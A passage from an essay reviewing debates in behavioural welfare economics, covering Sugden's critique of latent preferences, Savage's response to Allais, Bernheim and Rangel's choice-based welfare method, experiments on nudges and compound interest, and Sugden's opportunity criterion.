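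Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) point out a related limit in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. In the philosopher John Broome's account, which they use, a person reasons by moving from attitudes they already have to a new one. Someone who prefers *x* to *y*, and *y* to *z*, can reason their way to preferring *x* to *z*. But nobody can reason from the mere absence of a preference, such as a gap in their ranking.

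Economists often defend consistency with the "money pump", a series of trades that a person with inconsistent preferences would accept one by one and that would leave them poorer. Infante and colleagues answer with the example of someone who never trades. If she starts with a mug she keeps the mug, and if she starts with chocolate she keeps the chocolate, much as most of Knetsch's students did. No one can use a series of trades to take her money, yet her choices don't fit any ranking independent of what she owns.

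Infante and colleagues also borrow an argument from Michael Bacharach, an economist who studied how people frame decisions. Joe might prefer "the cake at the front" to "the apple at the back", but also prefer "the apple at the front" to "the cake at the back". As Joe describes them, these are four different options, so he hasn't contradicted himself. He looks inconsistent only to a theorist who treats a cake at the front and the same cake at the back as one option, and decision theory has no rule for deciding whether they are.

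On its own this argument is weaker, because Joe would probably agree that a cake's place on the counter has nothing to do with how good it is. Hausman thinks sound reasoning can recognize such irrelevant factors, and Infante and colleagues grant that this gives him an answer to Bacharach. But he has no answer to the case where SuperReasoner ignores the cake's position and still can't rank the options.

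### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied to the 2016 paper in the same issue of the journal. He argued that we can sometimes identify a person's latent preference without supposing that anything inside them has weighed every consideration. In his example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and so that Joe has a latent preference for fruit. Hausman is attacking the third step, since he infers the preference from Joe's known concerns and regrets without asking how a perfect reasoner would have arrived at it.

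Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *‘On the Econ within’* by filling in the story differently. Their Joe cares about his health, his appearance and life's small pleasures. He thinks it good to keep resolutions but bad to be a slave to them. In the cafeteria, hungry and facing the cake, he weighs all this and chooses cake. Later, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in a mirror, he weighs the same things, favours fruit, and regrets the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit.

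If the economist defers to Joe at the mirror, she has picked one of two contexts and called the other a source of error. A defender of behavioural welfare economics privately suggested to Infante and colleagues that Joe himself could say which context best represents his true self. They reply that his answer may well depend on where he is when he gives it.

I think each side is right about the Joe it describes. Hausman's Joe believes he is acting against his own judgement, and Sugden accepts nudges for people like that. Hausman's method doesn't reveal what a different Joe prefers if he may regret either choice. Neither side offers evidence about which Joe is more common.

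Hausman also proposed experiments that would reveal what people prefer by presenting the options without bias. Infante and colleagues object that nobody knows what an unbiased presentation is, and cite a well-established finding called preference reversal. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two options or to say how much money each is worth to them. For some pairs, people systematically choose one option but put a higher value on the other. Neither question is obviously biased, so the experimenter would already need to know people's true preferences to tell which question reveals them.

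### Is it the slow system?

Many psychologists divide thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, and produces impressions and impulses. System 2 is slow, effortful and conscious. Thaler and Sunstein use this distinction to organize the findings in *Nudge*, so they may think of the inner rational agent as System 2 and the shell as System 1. The supposed agent would then correspond to part of an accepted psychological theory.

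Some economists have built models on these lines. In one, a drug addict has a "cold" mode that plans far ahead and a "hot" mode that responds to surrounding cues. Infante and colleagues find this reasonable for people who repeatedly try to give up a drug. They are more sceptical when economists use similar models for ordinary inconsistencies. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, for example, explain why students are so cautious with small gambles in the laboratory by supposing that they have deliberately limited their access to cash to control their spending.

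Even if the two systems describe the mind well, it doesn't follow that slow thinking yields consistent preferences. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who did most to popularize the distinction, argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do. Infante and colleagues add an argument from evolution. System 1 is much older, so it must once have guided behaviour reasonably well by itself. System 2 came later and seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason why it should be able to make every decision alone. This argument is rather speculative, but it is enough to show that economists can't take for granted that System 2 can work without System 1. SuperReasoner already has the best System 2 imaginable, and he is stuck because he has no more reasons to work with, which thinking more slowly would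 not supply.

### Savage changes his mind

In one famous episode, slow thinking seems to recover a true preference. In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage presented his axioms for rational choice at a conference in Paris. They imply expected utility theory, under which a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the gamble with the highest total. During a lunch break the economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to make two imaginary choices, one between Gambles 1 and 2 and the other between Gambles 3 and 4. The table gives the chance of each prize. Dietrich and colleagues suggest multiplying the prizes by ten for a rough equivalent in 2020 money.

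| | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | – | 100% | – |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do, and so broke his own axioms. Suppose he values $500,000 at *u*, $2,500,000 at *v*, and nothing at zero. If he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then *u* > 0.10*v* + 0.89*u*, which simplifies to 0.11*u* > 0.10*v*. If he prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then 0.10*v* > 0.11*u*, which contradicts the first preference. He could restore consistency equally well by choosing Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

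Savage later settled the problem for himself by imagining a lottery with 100 tickets, in which each gamble pays as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4, so Savage ignored those tickets. On the other eleven, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 2, so both choices depend on whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

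Savage showed that a person can bring their preferences into line with a theory by reflecting on them. It is harder to show that he had preferred Gamble 3 all along. Infante and colleagues observe that he added a third choice to the first two and decided to trust his inclination in that one. Someone else might have trusted their inclination towards Gamble 4 and given up Gamble 1.

Dietrich and colleagues checked Savage's first answers for the kinds of error that behavioural welfare economists set out to correct. Allais had told him every prize and every probability, and nothing suggests that he misread them. He didn't act against his better judgement. His preference for Gamble 4 was an immediate intuition, so it didn't come from bad reasoning. One might call his failure to think of the lottery tickets at lunch an oversight, but it isn't what made Gamble 4 attractive to him. Savage trusted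 the lottery description because it matched the way he had set up his theory, and he admitted that he still found his original choices attractive.

Savage's attempt to explain the error doesn't help much. He describes a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because a total of $2,228.41 seems hardly any more. The man reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and realizes his mistake. Savage doesn't explain why the second thought is the right one. The price of the car may make $93.85 look too small, or it may look too large when the man considers it by itself.

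Other people don't necessarily follow Savage. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried his argument on 29 people in a study published in 1974. The 59 percent who initially chose as Savage had at lunch read his argument, attributed to a "Dr S". The rest read a case for Allais's side from a "Dr A". Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A's argument was slightly more persuasive. The study was too small to prove much, but it doesn't support the idea that everyone would call the same choice an error once someone explained it.

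One of the few worked-out methods of purification deals with this kind of inconsistency. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed it in 2001 for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient with only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey as a guide. The doctor fits a model in which people give probabilities more or less weight than they should, then replaces those weights with the true probabilities. On this model, people would make the usual choices in Allais's gambles because they give more weight to the step from 99 to 100 percent than to the step from 10 to 11 percent.

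Infante and colleagues question whether anyone has made a mistake. People who have just read that a chance is 1 percent will say, if asked, that it is 1 percent. They choose *as if* they had the odds wrong, but that only means that their choices don't fit expected utility theory. Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor using the method, since she has to decide somehow. They call it "regularisation" and compare it to what an economist does when a model of unemployment requires each worker to live in one place, but some workers have two homes or none. The economist assigns each of them one home, without claiming to have found out where they really live. Likewise, the doctor's adjusted figures may be a sensible basis for a decision, but she can't present them as the patient's own judgement.

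### Consistency without a reasoner

The philosopher Lukas Beck denies that purified preferences must come from reasoning inside the person. On his account, Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes fit together and otherwise differ as little as possible from the real Joe's. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose fruit, and nevertheless intends to take the cake. Replacing his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit removes the conflict with only one change. We find this change by comparing Joe's attitudes with one another, so we don't need to know how he formed them or whether some part of him reasons perfectly.

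Beck has a good answer to the charge that purification rests on a far-fetched psychology. But Joe could also make his attitudes fit together equally well with a single change by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Beck recognizes the problem and breaks the tie with evidence from outside Joe's preferences, such as the commonplace that health is good for people. He can do this because he treats preferences as evidence of a person's welfare, not as what welfare consists of. But then, when there is a tie, Joe's purified preference depends on what is generally good for people. SuperReasoner is an even harder case for Beck, because SuperReasoner's attitudes don't clash. He has no ranking of cake and fruit, and either ranking would fit with everything else he thinks.

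Fumagalli (2025) offers a broader defence in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He distinguishes "ideal" preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from "informed" preferences, which they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. He considers the theory that welfare consists in satisfying ideal preferences untenable, so he doesn't have to say what SuperReasoner would choose. Like Beck, whom he cites, he holds that an economist can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without asking what process produced them. He also holds that preferences don't have to be complete or perfectly consistent, only informed and consistent enough.

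Fumagalli says that even if what people will pay for something varies with the framing, economists can still set a lower and an upper limit on its value to them. A mug, for example, might be worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to the typical student. The university could then conclude that this student is better off with a mug than with $2, and better off with $10 than with a mug. These conclusions are useful and don't depend on a hidden reasoner, but they don't answer the university's question about $5, which falls inside the range. A choice architect will often have the same problem, because a nudge works on people whose choices change with the presentation.

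Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, were willing to revise them once they noticed the circle. This suggests that people care about consistency. But a person can break the circle by reversing any of the three choices, and, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, an economist who wants to correct the person's choices has to know which one was wrong. As with Savage, settling on a consistent ranking doesn't show that the person had it before.

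### Doing without the chooser's judgement

By 2022 Hausman had changed his mind and accepted that Thaler and Sunstein's position does commit them to an inner rational agent. He looked for another way to justify nudges. He denied the first step of the argument, that a choice architect must go by the chooser's own judgements, and so gave up the AJBT standard.

Hausman's example is Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She knew what was in the mousse and nobody forced it on her, so Hausman doesn't think her preferences can settle whether she made a mistake. He relies instead on rules of thumb about what is good for most people, such as that two helpings of mousse are bad for most overfed, middle-aged Americans and that most Americans save too little for retirement. These rules have exceptions, and he wouldn't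 use them to justify coercion. But he thinks they are good enough to justify putting the fruit in front, even if the director doesn't know whether Mary in particular will benefit, because anyone who wants the mousse can still have it.

This gets rid of the inner rational agent, and it is the open paternalism that Sugden asked defenders of nudges to admit to. It also gives up the phrase "as judged by themselves", which Thaler thought of printing in bold. Jane, who loves rich food and doesn't care about living to a great age, becomes an exception to a rule meant to be right for most people.

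One of the premises Hausman calls uncontroversial is that mousse has no generally important benefit that fruit lacks. But people eat mousse because it is delicious, and Joe's difficulty was deciding how much that should weigh against his health. Hausman no longer needs to assume a rational agent inside Joe who can decide this, because the policymaker decides it for Joe.

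## Can a mistaken choice be identified without a hidden rational agent?

Unlike Hausman, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel want to go on judging people's welfare by their own choices, but without attributing a complete set of hidden preferences to them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use the choices themselves as the guide to welfare, whatever lies behind them. Their method, as Bernheim later spelled it out, has two steps:

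1. Discard the choices that the person demonstrably made while misunderstanding the options.
2. Among the choices that remain, count *x* as better than *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

### What the remaining choices can rank

Suppose a worker orders a snack for next week, sometimes just after lunch and sometimes in the late afternoon, but always for delivery at the same hour. She chooses as follows.

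| Snacks on offer | Her choice after lunch | Her choice in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Mars bar | Apple | Mars bar |
| Apple, liquorice | Apple | Apple |
| Mars bar, liquorice | Mars bar | Mars bar |
| All three | Apple | Mars bar |

She never takes liquorice when she could have something else, so the apple and the Mars bar are both better for her than liquorice. But she sometimes takes the apple when she could have the Mars bar, and sometimes the reverse. Bernheim and Rangel leave those two unranked, without asking which of her choices shows what she really wants.

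Again, *c*(*S*, *f*) is what a person picks from the options *S* under the presentation *f*. Bernheim and Rangel call *f* an "ancillary condition", which is anything that can affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are, including the time of choosing. Then *x* is better than *y* if the person never picks *y* in any remaining situation where *S* contains both.

The first step can determine the ranking. If an economist had evidence that hungry workers misread the order form, she could delete the right-hand column, and the apple would come first. Deleting the left-hand column instead would put the Mars bar first. When someone plans one thing and later does another, as many of Read and van Leeuwen's workers did, Bernheim and Rangel agree that the choices alone can't show which one to trust, so they allow an economist to keep both and leave the options unranked.

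A ranking with gaps is still usable if it never runs in a circle, and this one can't. Suppose it put *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. Now offer the person all three. She can't choose *y*, because *x* is available. For the same reason she can't choose *z* while *y* is there, or *x* while *z* is there. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three rankings must be wrong. (The proof requires the economist to know, or be able to predict, what she would pick from all three.)

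Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any rule that never overrules a choice the economist has kept must leave at least as many pairs unranked as theirs does.

However, a single stray choice can undo a ranking. If the worker once picked liquorice over an apple, and the economist had no grounds for discarding that choice, the apple would no longer count as better. Fewer rankings are likely to survive as the economist observes more situations, and Bernheim and Rangel admit that almost none might survive across every conceivable situation.

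Some economists would rather rank the options even when a person's preferences conflict. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) treat a person whose preferences conflict over time much like a group of people who disagree. Each "self" gives its favourite option 1 and its least favourite 0, and the economist adds up the scores. Suppose the worker gives the apple 1, the Mars bar 0.8 and liquorice 0 after lunch, but gives the Mars bar 1, the apple 0.3 and liquorice 0 when hungry. The Mars bar ranks first with a total of 1.8, ahead of the apple with 1.3.

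In one version of the rule, removing a snack she never wanted can change the result, because the scores depend on what is on offer. If the firm stops supplying liquorice, each self's second choice becomes its last choice and drops to 0, so the apple and the Mars bar tie at 1 each. Peitler and Schlag's other version avoids this by scoring every possible option, including those not on offer, but somebody then has to decide which options are possible. Both versions also weight her two moods equally, and nothing in her choices shows that this weighting is right.

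### Norma and the boxes

The first step of the method needs a test for mistakes. Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then work out the true preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tries to avoid this circularity with a definition that doesn't mention preferences. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences, given the information available to her, and would have chosen another option over this one if she had understood.

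His example is Norma, who must choose between two closed boxes. Somebody has told her that the red box contains apples and the yellow box pears, but she misremembers and takes the yellow box, thinking it contains bananas. This meets the first condition but not necessarily the second, because she may prefer pears to apples anyway. If she would take the red box after looking inside both, her original choice was a mistake, and someone choosing on her behalf should pick the red one.

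Regret would not be enough to show that a choice was mistaken. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the apples, she may have changed her mind. If she says she forgot that the box held pears, she has identified a false belief about its contents. An economist could also have asked her beforehand what she thought was in each box. In other cases Bernheim would check whether people notice and remember the relevant facts, for example by tracking their eyes as they read a list, or whether they understand a concept that the decision depends on.

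The definition also limits what an economist can claim. Bernheim imagines a man called Norman who never orders salad, and an economist who believes that Norman really prefers salad but orders other food out of habit. If Norman wouldn't order salad in any setting, Bernheim won't accept that salad would make Norman better off by Norman's own judgement.

Sugden had criticized the method in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021), he replies to Bernheim and other commentators, conceding that he was unfair to call the second step "rather unhelpful" and that it doesn't invoke an inner rational agent. He still thinks the first step is a form of preference purification, since it appeals to the choice Norma would have made if she had reasoned correctly. But he allows that purification may be unobjectionable in a case like hers.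 This seems right, because here it only requires asking what Norma would have chosen if she had remembered where the pears were.

### One investment, two descriptions

Bernheim's main application of the method is more difficult. In *The Effect of Financial Education on the Quality of Decision Making* (2014), Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi study whether people misjudge investments because they don't understand compound interest, which is interest earned on both the original sum and earlier interest. They give the example of $10 invested for 15 days at 6 percent a day, which grows to 10 × 1.06¹⁵, or about $24. A promise of $24 in 15 days therefore offers the same money at the same time. Patient and impatient people may value that promise differently, but anyone who can do the calculation should value the investment and the promise equally.

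*Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2021), a later version of the paper, reports two experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 504 people in 2014 and 401 in 2018. Participants valued each of ten future payments twice. The payments were between $12 and $20 and due in 36 or 72 days. In the payout version, the experimenters promised a sum, such as $20 in 72 days. In the rate version, they offered to invest a smaller sum, such as $10 at 1 percent a day for 72 days, and pay out the proceeds. Participants chose between each payment and various amounts of immediate cash until the experimenters knew, to within 20 cents, how much cash the participants considered as good as the payment. The experimenters did not tell participants that the tasks came in matching pairs, and they might carry out any of the participants' choices for real money.

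Participants with no training in compound interest valued a dollar of future money at about 72 cents on average in the payout version and 60 cents in the rate version. Roughly 60 percent of them gave a lower value in the rate version, but others gave a higher one. The absolute difference between the two valuations averaged about 25 cents per dollar.

Ambuehl and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of harm. Suppose someone values $24 in 15 days at $18 today, but values the equivalent investment at only $14. If he has to choose between the investment and $16 in cash, he takes the cash and gives up something worth $18 to him, so he loses $2. He loses the most, almost the full $4 gap between his valuations, when the cash offer is just above $14.

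The calculation assumes that $18 is the right figure. The researchers justified this in 2014 by arguing that people who misunderstand compound interest are likely to make mistakes when an option is described by its interest rate. When the payout is spelled out, the same misunderstanding "gives us no reason to second-guess choices". On this view, seeing the payout is like looking inside Norma's boxes.

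Investment firms describe a fund's performance to customers in two ways, as an annual percentage return or as what $1,000 invested in 2012 would be worth now. Sugden argues that neither description is the correct one. He compares them to two languages, with compound interest as the rules for translating between them. Someone who isn't fluent in those rules may value the same investment inconsistently, but this doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

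Bernheim replies that Norma, whom Sugden also uses as the investor, cares only about how much money she receives and when. This has some force, because people spend dollars, not rates of return. If she calculates the interest on $10 at 1 percent a day for 72 days by adding ten cents a day, she will expect $17.20 but receive about $20. She then has a false belief about the payout, much like her belief about the bananas. Ambuehl and colleagues found that this simple-interest calculation was the most common mistake, so some participants probably held such beliefs.

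Sugden's objection is stronger for people who never worked out a figure. A perfectly rational investor would first calculate the payout and then discount it for the delay, and an economist could check the calculation for errors. Sugden doubts that people untrained in finance think in those two steps. Someone who reads "1 percent a day" and decides that it feels like $12 may have no belief about the payout that could be true or false.

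The payout version can also hide how high a return is. Participants valued a dollar due in 72 days at about 70 cents. Anyone who refuses to pay 71 cents for that dollar is turning down a return of nearly half a percent a day, or more than 450 percent a year. Many participants might have reconsidered if they had seen the offer stated as a rate. An economist who trusted the rate version could therefore say that the payout version had misled them.

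Ambuehl and colleagues acknowledge that such steep discounting suggests other errors, such as excessive impatience or a mistaken fear that the experimenters wouldn't pay. They argue that these needn't spoil comparisons between training programmes. In simplified form, suppose a person's valuation is *A* × *v*(*y*), where *y* is the payout she expects and *A* reflects her impatience and distrust. If she expects *y*₁ in the payout version and *y*₂ in the rate version, the gap is *A* × |*v*(*y*₁) − *v*(*y*₂)|. Correcting her impatience would change *A*, which would multiply all her gaps by the same number without changing which programme reduced them most. This is a good answer to the worry about impatience, but not to Sugden, who questions whether there is a *y*₂ at all.

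The gap is useful even if Sugden is right. It is the same size whichever valuation is correct, so it measures how inconsistent people are without showing which valuation is wrong. In 2014 the researchers showed some participants a video about compound interest. Their scores on a test of the subject rose from 39 to 68 percent, and their valuations in the rate version rose by 14 cents per dollar. The video was a success by the usual standards, but the average gap fell only from 24.4 cents to 22.9, because the video also raised the valuations of people who had already been overestimating compound interest. In 2018 the researchers added practice questions with feedback, and the gap fell from 25.7 cents to 18.6.

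Two further results make it harder to treat the payout version as a fixed benchmark. The 2018 training also raised valuations in the payout version, by 7 to 8 cents, although understanding a promise of $20 doesn't require knowing about compound interest. The researchers regard this as a side effect and still find an improvement after adjusting for it. In 2014 they had also tested a video that kept the stirring anecdotes about small sums growing into fortunes but dropped most of the teaching. It raised test scores only slightly but reduced the gap to 19.8 cents, a larger reduction than the full video produced, so making saving sound exciting can make people more consistent even when they learn little.

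### Starting from what people care about

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts most of Sugden's case against latent preferences but thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method survives it. She first argues that if latent preferences are real states of mind, then everyone whose choices vary with context must be acting against a judgement they already hold, which is implausible. If they are only the preferences a person would have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone might have no wish to read if she knew everything in print, but that is no reason to deny her access to a library now.

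Thoma starts from the desires that underlie preferences, which she calls a person's subjective interests. A customer in a cafeteria may not have a ranking of the snacks, but she does want things from a snack, such as good taste, a low price and not too much harm to her health. She forms a preference only when she has to choose, by weighing these desires against each other. The preference can be mistaken by her own standards if it rests on a false belief about which snack would satisfy her desires. If a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because she thinks it contains meat, an economist can disregard that choice without assuming that she has a complete ranking of snacks.

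This also gives Thoma a reason for leaving gaps. If the customer takes whichever of the chocolate and the banana is at eye level, her desires may be too vague to favour either, and each choice may reflect a reasonable way of weighing them. If she never takes liquorice, wherever it is placed, that suggests it does worse on any weighing she would accept. Thoma would also leave a gap where a choice might be mistaken but the evidence is thin, because she thinks anyone who wants to overrule a choice should meet a high standard of proof.

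Sugden replies that context-dependence may go "all the way down", so that a person's sense of what matters depends on context just as much as her choice of snack does. He cites Kahneman's maxim that whatever we are thinking about seems more important than it is. A customer who has just read about heart disease may sincerely care more about her health than she did an hour earlier. If so, Thoma's "current" subjective interests change from moment to moment.

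The reply weakens Thoma's account of why the method works more than it weakens the method itself. If the customer's desires shift, her choices between chocolate and bananas will probably conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel's method will leave the two unranked. If she still never chooses liquorice, it seems reasonable to conclude that she is better off without it. An economist can also still tell the vegetarian what is in the mince pie. But an economist who wants to correct a choice has the harder task of saying which of the customer's changing desires it should have satisfied.

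Thoma concedes that her approach, like Sunstein's, allows paternalism about means. She also wonders why anyone who defers to people's mistaken views about what is good for them should stop deferring when the mistake is about means.

### Errors too obvious to define

Sunstein called his answer to Sugden in the same exchange "brisk". Sugden roughly paraphrases him as saying that the concepts may be imperfect, but people's errors are so obvious and harmful that nobody needs to define error before acting on them. Sugden finds this frustrating, because he was criticizing what Thaler and Sunstein had actually written about preference, welfare and error.

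Some errors are obvious. Bernheim describes American visitors to London who look left, see nothing coming and step in front of traffic approaching from the right. Anyone who can pull them back should do so, and they will be grateful. But these visitors would agree at once that they had made a mistake, and the important question is how many policies deal with people who would agree so readily.

Fuel-economy rules are a good test. When the US government assesses standards for new cars, it counts drivers' fuel savings as a benefit, alongside cleaner air. Yet buyers could already have chosen a more economical car. If many didn't, they made a mistake, something else kept them from the better deal, or they wanted to spend their money on other things.

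Some car buyers may well be mistaken, because American labels give fuel economy in miles per gallon, which is easy to misread. Over 10,000 miles, going from 20 to 25 miles per gallon saves 100 gallons, while going from 40 to 50 saves only 50, although the second improvement looks twice as big. A buyer who misjudges these savings is in Norma's position. An economist could show the buyer the same cars with their yearly fuel costs and see whether she changes her mind.

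Now suppose she has seen the costs. The economical car costs $2,000 more and will save her $400 a year for 12 years, or $4,800 in all, and she still buys the cheaper one. Whether this is an error depends on how heavily she should discount future savings. At 7 percent a year, the savings are worth about $3,180 today, and the economical car is worth the extra money. At 20 percent, they are worth about $1,780, and she is right to refuse it. She might discount at 20 percent because she has expensive debts or because she is impatient. She may also expect to sell the car early, or prefer the way the cheaper one drives. A regulator who insists that she has made an obvious mistake is substituting his own discount rate for hers.

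In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), Sunstein recognizes that some disagreements are of this kind. He proposes that regulators presume that people's informed choices are good for them, but drop the presumption when a choice seems likely to make someone's life go worse. The reason may be missing information or a behavioural bias, "identifiable or not". He adds that the problem is sometimes a philosophical one about what it means to have a good life. But Bernheim's test would not count a bias that nobody can identify, and the buyer who has read the fuel costs has no reason to accept that she has such a bias.

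### Does the nudge reduce the error?

Economists have begun to estimate the welfare effects of nudges by experiment, and their results depend on how they measure error. In *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, Hunt Allcott, Daniel Cohen, William Morrison and Dmitry Taubinsky (2022) tested fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. They measure a buyer's bias in money, as the difference between what she would pay for a product and what she would pay if she made no errors. Both labels moved people towards the choices their designers would want, but on the researchers' model both may have reduced welfare, because they made errors vary more from person to person.

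Suppose one buyer undervalues an economical car by $300 and another values it correctly. A label has no effect on the first buyer but leads the second to overvalue the car by $200. The average undervaluation falls from $150 to $50, but the buyers are worse off overall because large errors do disproportionate harm. They lead to more wrong purchases as well as costlier ones. Ambuehl and colleagues show that the expected loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, and here the sum of the squares rises from 300² = 90,000 to 300² + 200² = 130,000. The 2014 video on compound interest had a similar fault because it raised everyone's valuations, whether or not they were too low.

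This is a serious warning to choice architects who judge a nudge by whether more people eat salad or save for retirement. It also depends heavily on an estimate of what each buyer would pay if free of error, which Ambuehl and colleagues take from a second, simpler description of the same option. This method works best when the two descriptions differ only in how easy they are to understand, and less well when people disagree about how much health or future money should count.

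Another approach is to ask people what a nudge is worth to them. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Judd Kessler (2019) studied letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. They measured how much households would pay to keep receiving the letters, so they didn't have to decide which households had been using too much energy. They concluded that the letters did more good than harm, but much less good than the energy savings alone would suggest, because changing habits takes money and effort and some people dislike the comparison. This method comes closer than a measure of bias to letting people judge for themselves. But the amount a household will pay is another valuation that may depend on how the experimenter asks for it.

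## How does Sugden judge an economy by the opportunities it gives people?

Sunstein, Bernheim and Thoma disagree about how to tell whether a choice was good for the person who made it. They all think economists need some way to tell, because governments and employers have to decide what to do for people. Sugden thinks economists don't need one if they change whom they advise.

### Whom is the economist advising?

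Economists who recommend policies usually write as if for a social planner, an imaginary official who wants the best for everyone and has the power to bring it about. Some philosophers write for an imaginary assembly debating what is good for people, all things considered. Sugden (2019), in *The community of advantage*, a short account of his 2018 book, objects that both groups are looking for a "view from nowhere", which isn't any actual person's view of what is good for them. In the approach he calls contractarian, he addresses citizens as individuals and advises them on agreements that each could accept for their own reasons.

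Sugden's approach comes from the American economist James Buchanan. As Sugden explains in *What should economists do now?*, Buchanan complained that economists habitually give advice as if to a benevolent despot. They treat the market as a device for reaching the despot's goals and judge it by how well it reaches them. Buchanan thought the market was simply the exchanges that people chose to make with one another, not "a means toward the accomplishment of anything".

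A contractarian objects that a paternalistic proposal is addressed to the wrong person. Someone who thinks Jane would be better off without cake should tell Jane. The review *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sugden's reply to people who ask what he would do about the diets of dangerously overweight fellow citizens. Sugden says that if a stranger in a roadside restaurant ordered a huge breakfast in mid-afternoon, he would do nothing, because it would be none of his business. The people who ask usually mean what a benevolent autocrat should do, and Sugden answers that he is neither an autocrat nor an adviser to one.

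Sugden finds the planner's viewpoint in *Nudge* too. Thaler and Sunstein end their chapter on retirement saving by writing that "we" should try harder to help "them" get the decision right. Very few of their readers design pension schemes, but nearly all have to save. He suggests that a typical reader would more naturally write that *they* should try harder to help *us*.

Sugden's approach leaves room for regulation. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might well want an agency to make insurers display the most important clauses prominently. Sugden also supports rules against needlessly complicated prices and is willing to consider compulsory saving for retirement. His argument for compulsory saving is that people who save nothing may vote to make others pay for their old age, so careful savers have an interest in a rule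 that binds everyone. This argument doesn't rely on the claim that people miscalculate. In each case he can put the argument to the people whom the rule would affect.

### A pension at thirty

A contractarian still needs to know what is in a citizen's interest. Sugden begins his answer with a 30-year-old choosing a pension plan. She can't know what will matter to her at 70 or 80. She may want to take a world cruise, pay for care if she develops dementia, help her children buy a home, or leave her money to a charity for stray dogs. But she doesn't have to decide this now to see that a larger pension would be better than a smaller one. A financial adviser could tell her the same thing without having a view on how she should spend her old age.

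She wants the pension to give her a large opportunity set, meaning everything she could obtain by choosing, whatever she actually chooses. Sugden generalizes this into the Individual Opportunity Criterion, the principle that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity, including more chances to change their mind. If the set *O*′ contains everything in *O* and something else worth having, then *O*′ is better for that person.

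The criterion doesn't require anyone to have consistent preferences. For the worker who wants an apple after lunch but a Mars bar in the late afternoon, an economist can recommend a snack trolley that carries both over one that carries only apples, without deciding which preference to trust.

She might reply that the afternoon's Mars bar is no benefit to the person she is at lunch. Many economists model inconsistent people this way, as a series of selves with conflicting interests. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, a reply to the economist Christian Schubert, Sugden instead describes a "continuing" person, who regards the preferences she will act on later as her own, even if she can't predict them or would like them to be different. Accepting them in advance amounts to leaving a decision to herself. By the time she has to choose, she may have thought hard about it or cultivated better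 tastes, and the criterion leaves her free to do either.

Sugden connects this with consumer sovereignty, an old idea in economics. On his view, consumers are sovereign if producers supply what they ask and pay for, whether or not they have good reasons for asking. Welfare economists often take the idea to mean that each person's preferences should count in a judgement about what is good for society. Sugden points out that a sovereign gives orders that her subjects carry out, rather than reporting her preferences to an observer who decides how much weight to give them.

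The pension is a persuasive example partly because money can buy almost anything, and a pensioner can leave what she doesn't need in the bank. Other options, such as a plate of cake on one's desk, are harder to ignore. Sugden accepts that some people want to restrict their own future options, but he regards them as exceptions and thinks the criterion represents most people's interests well enough for economic policy.

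### Why one person's options are not enough

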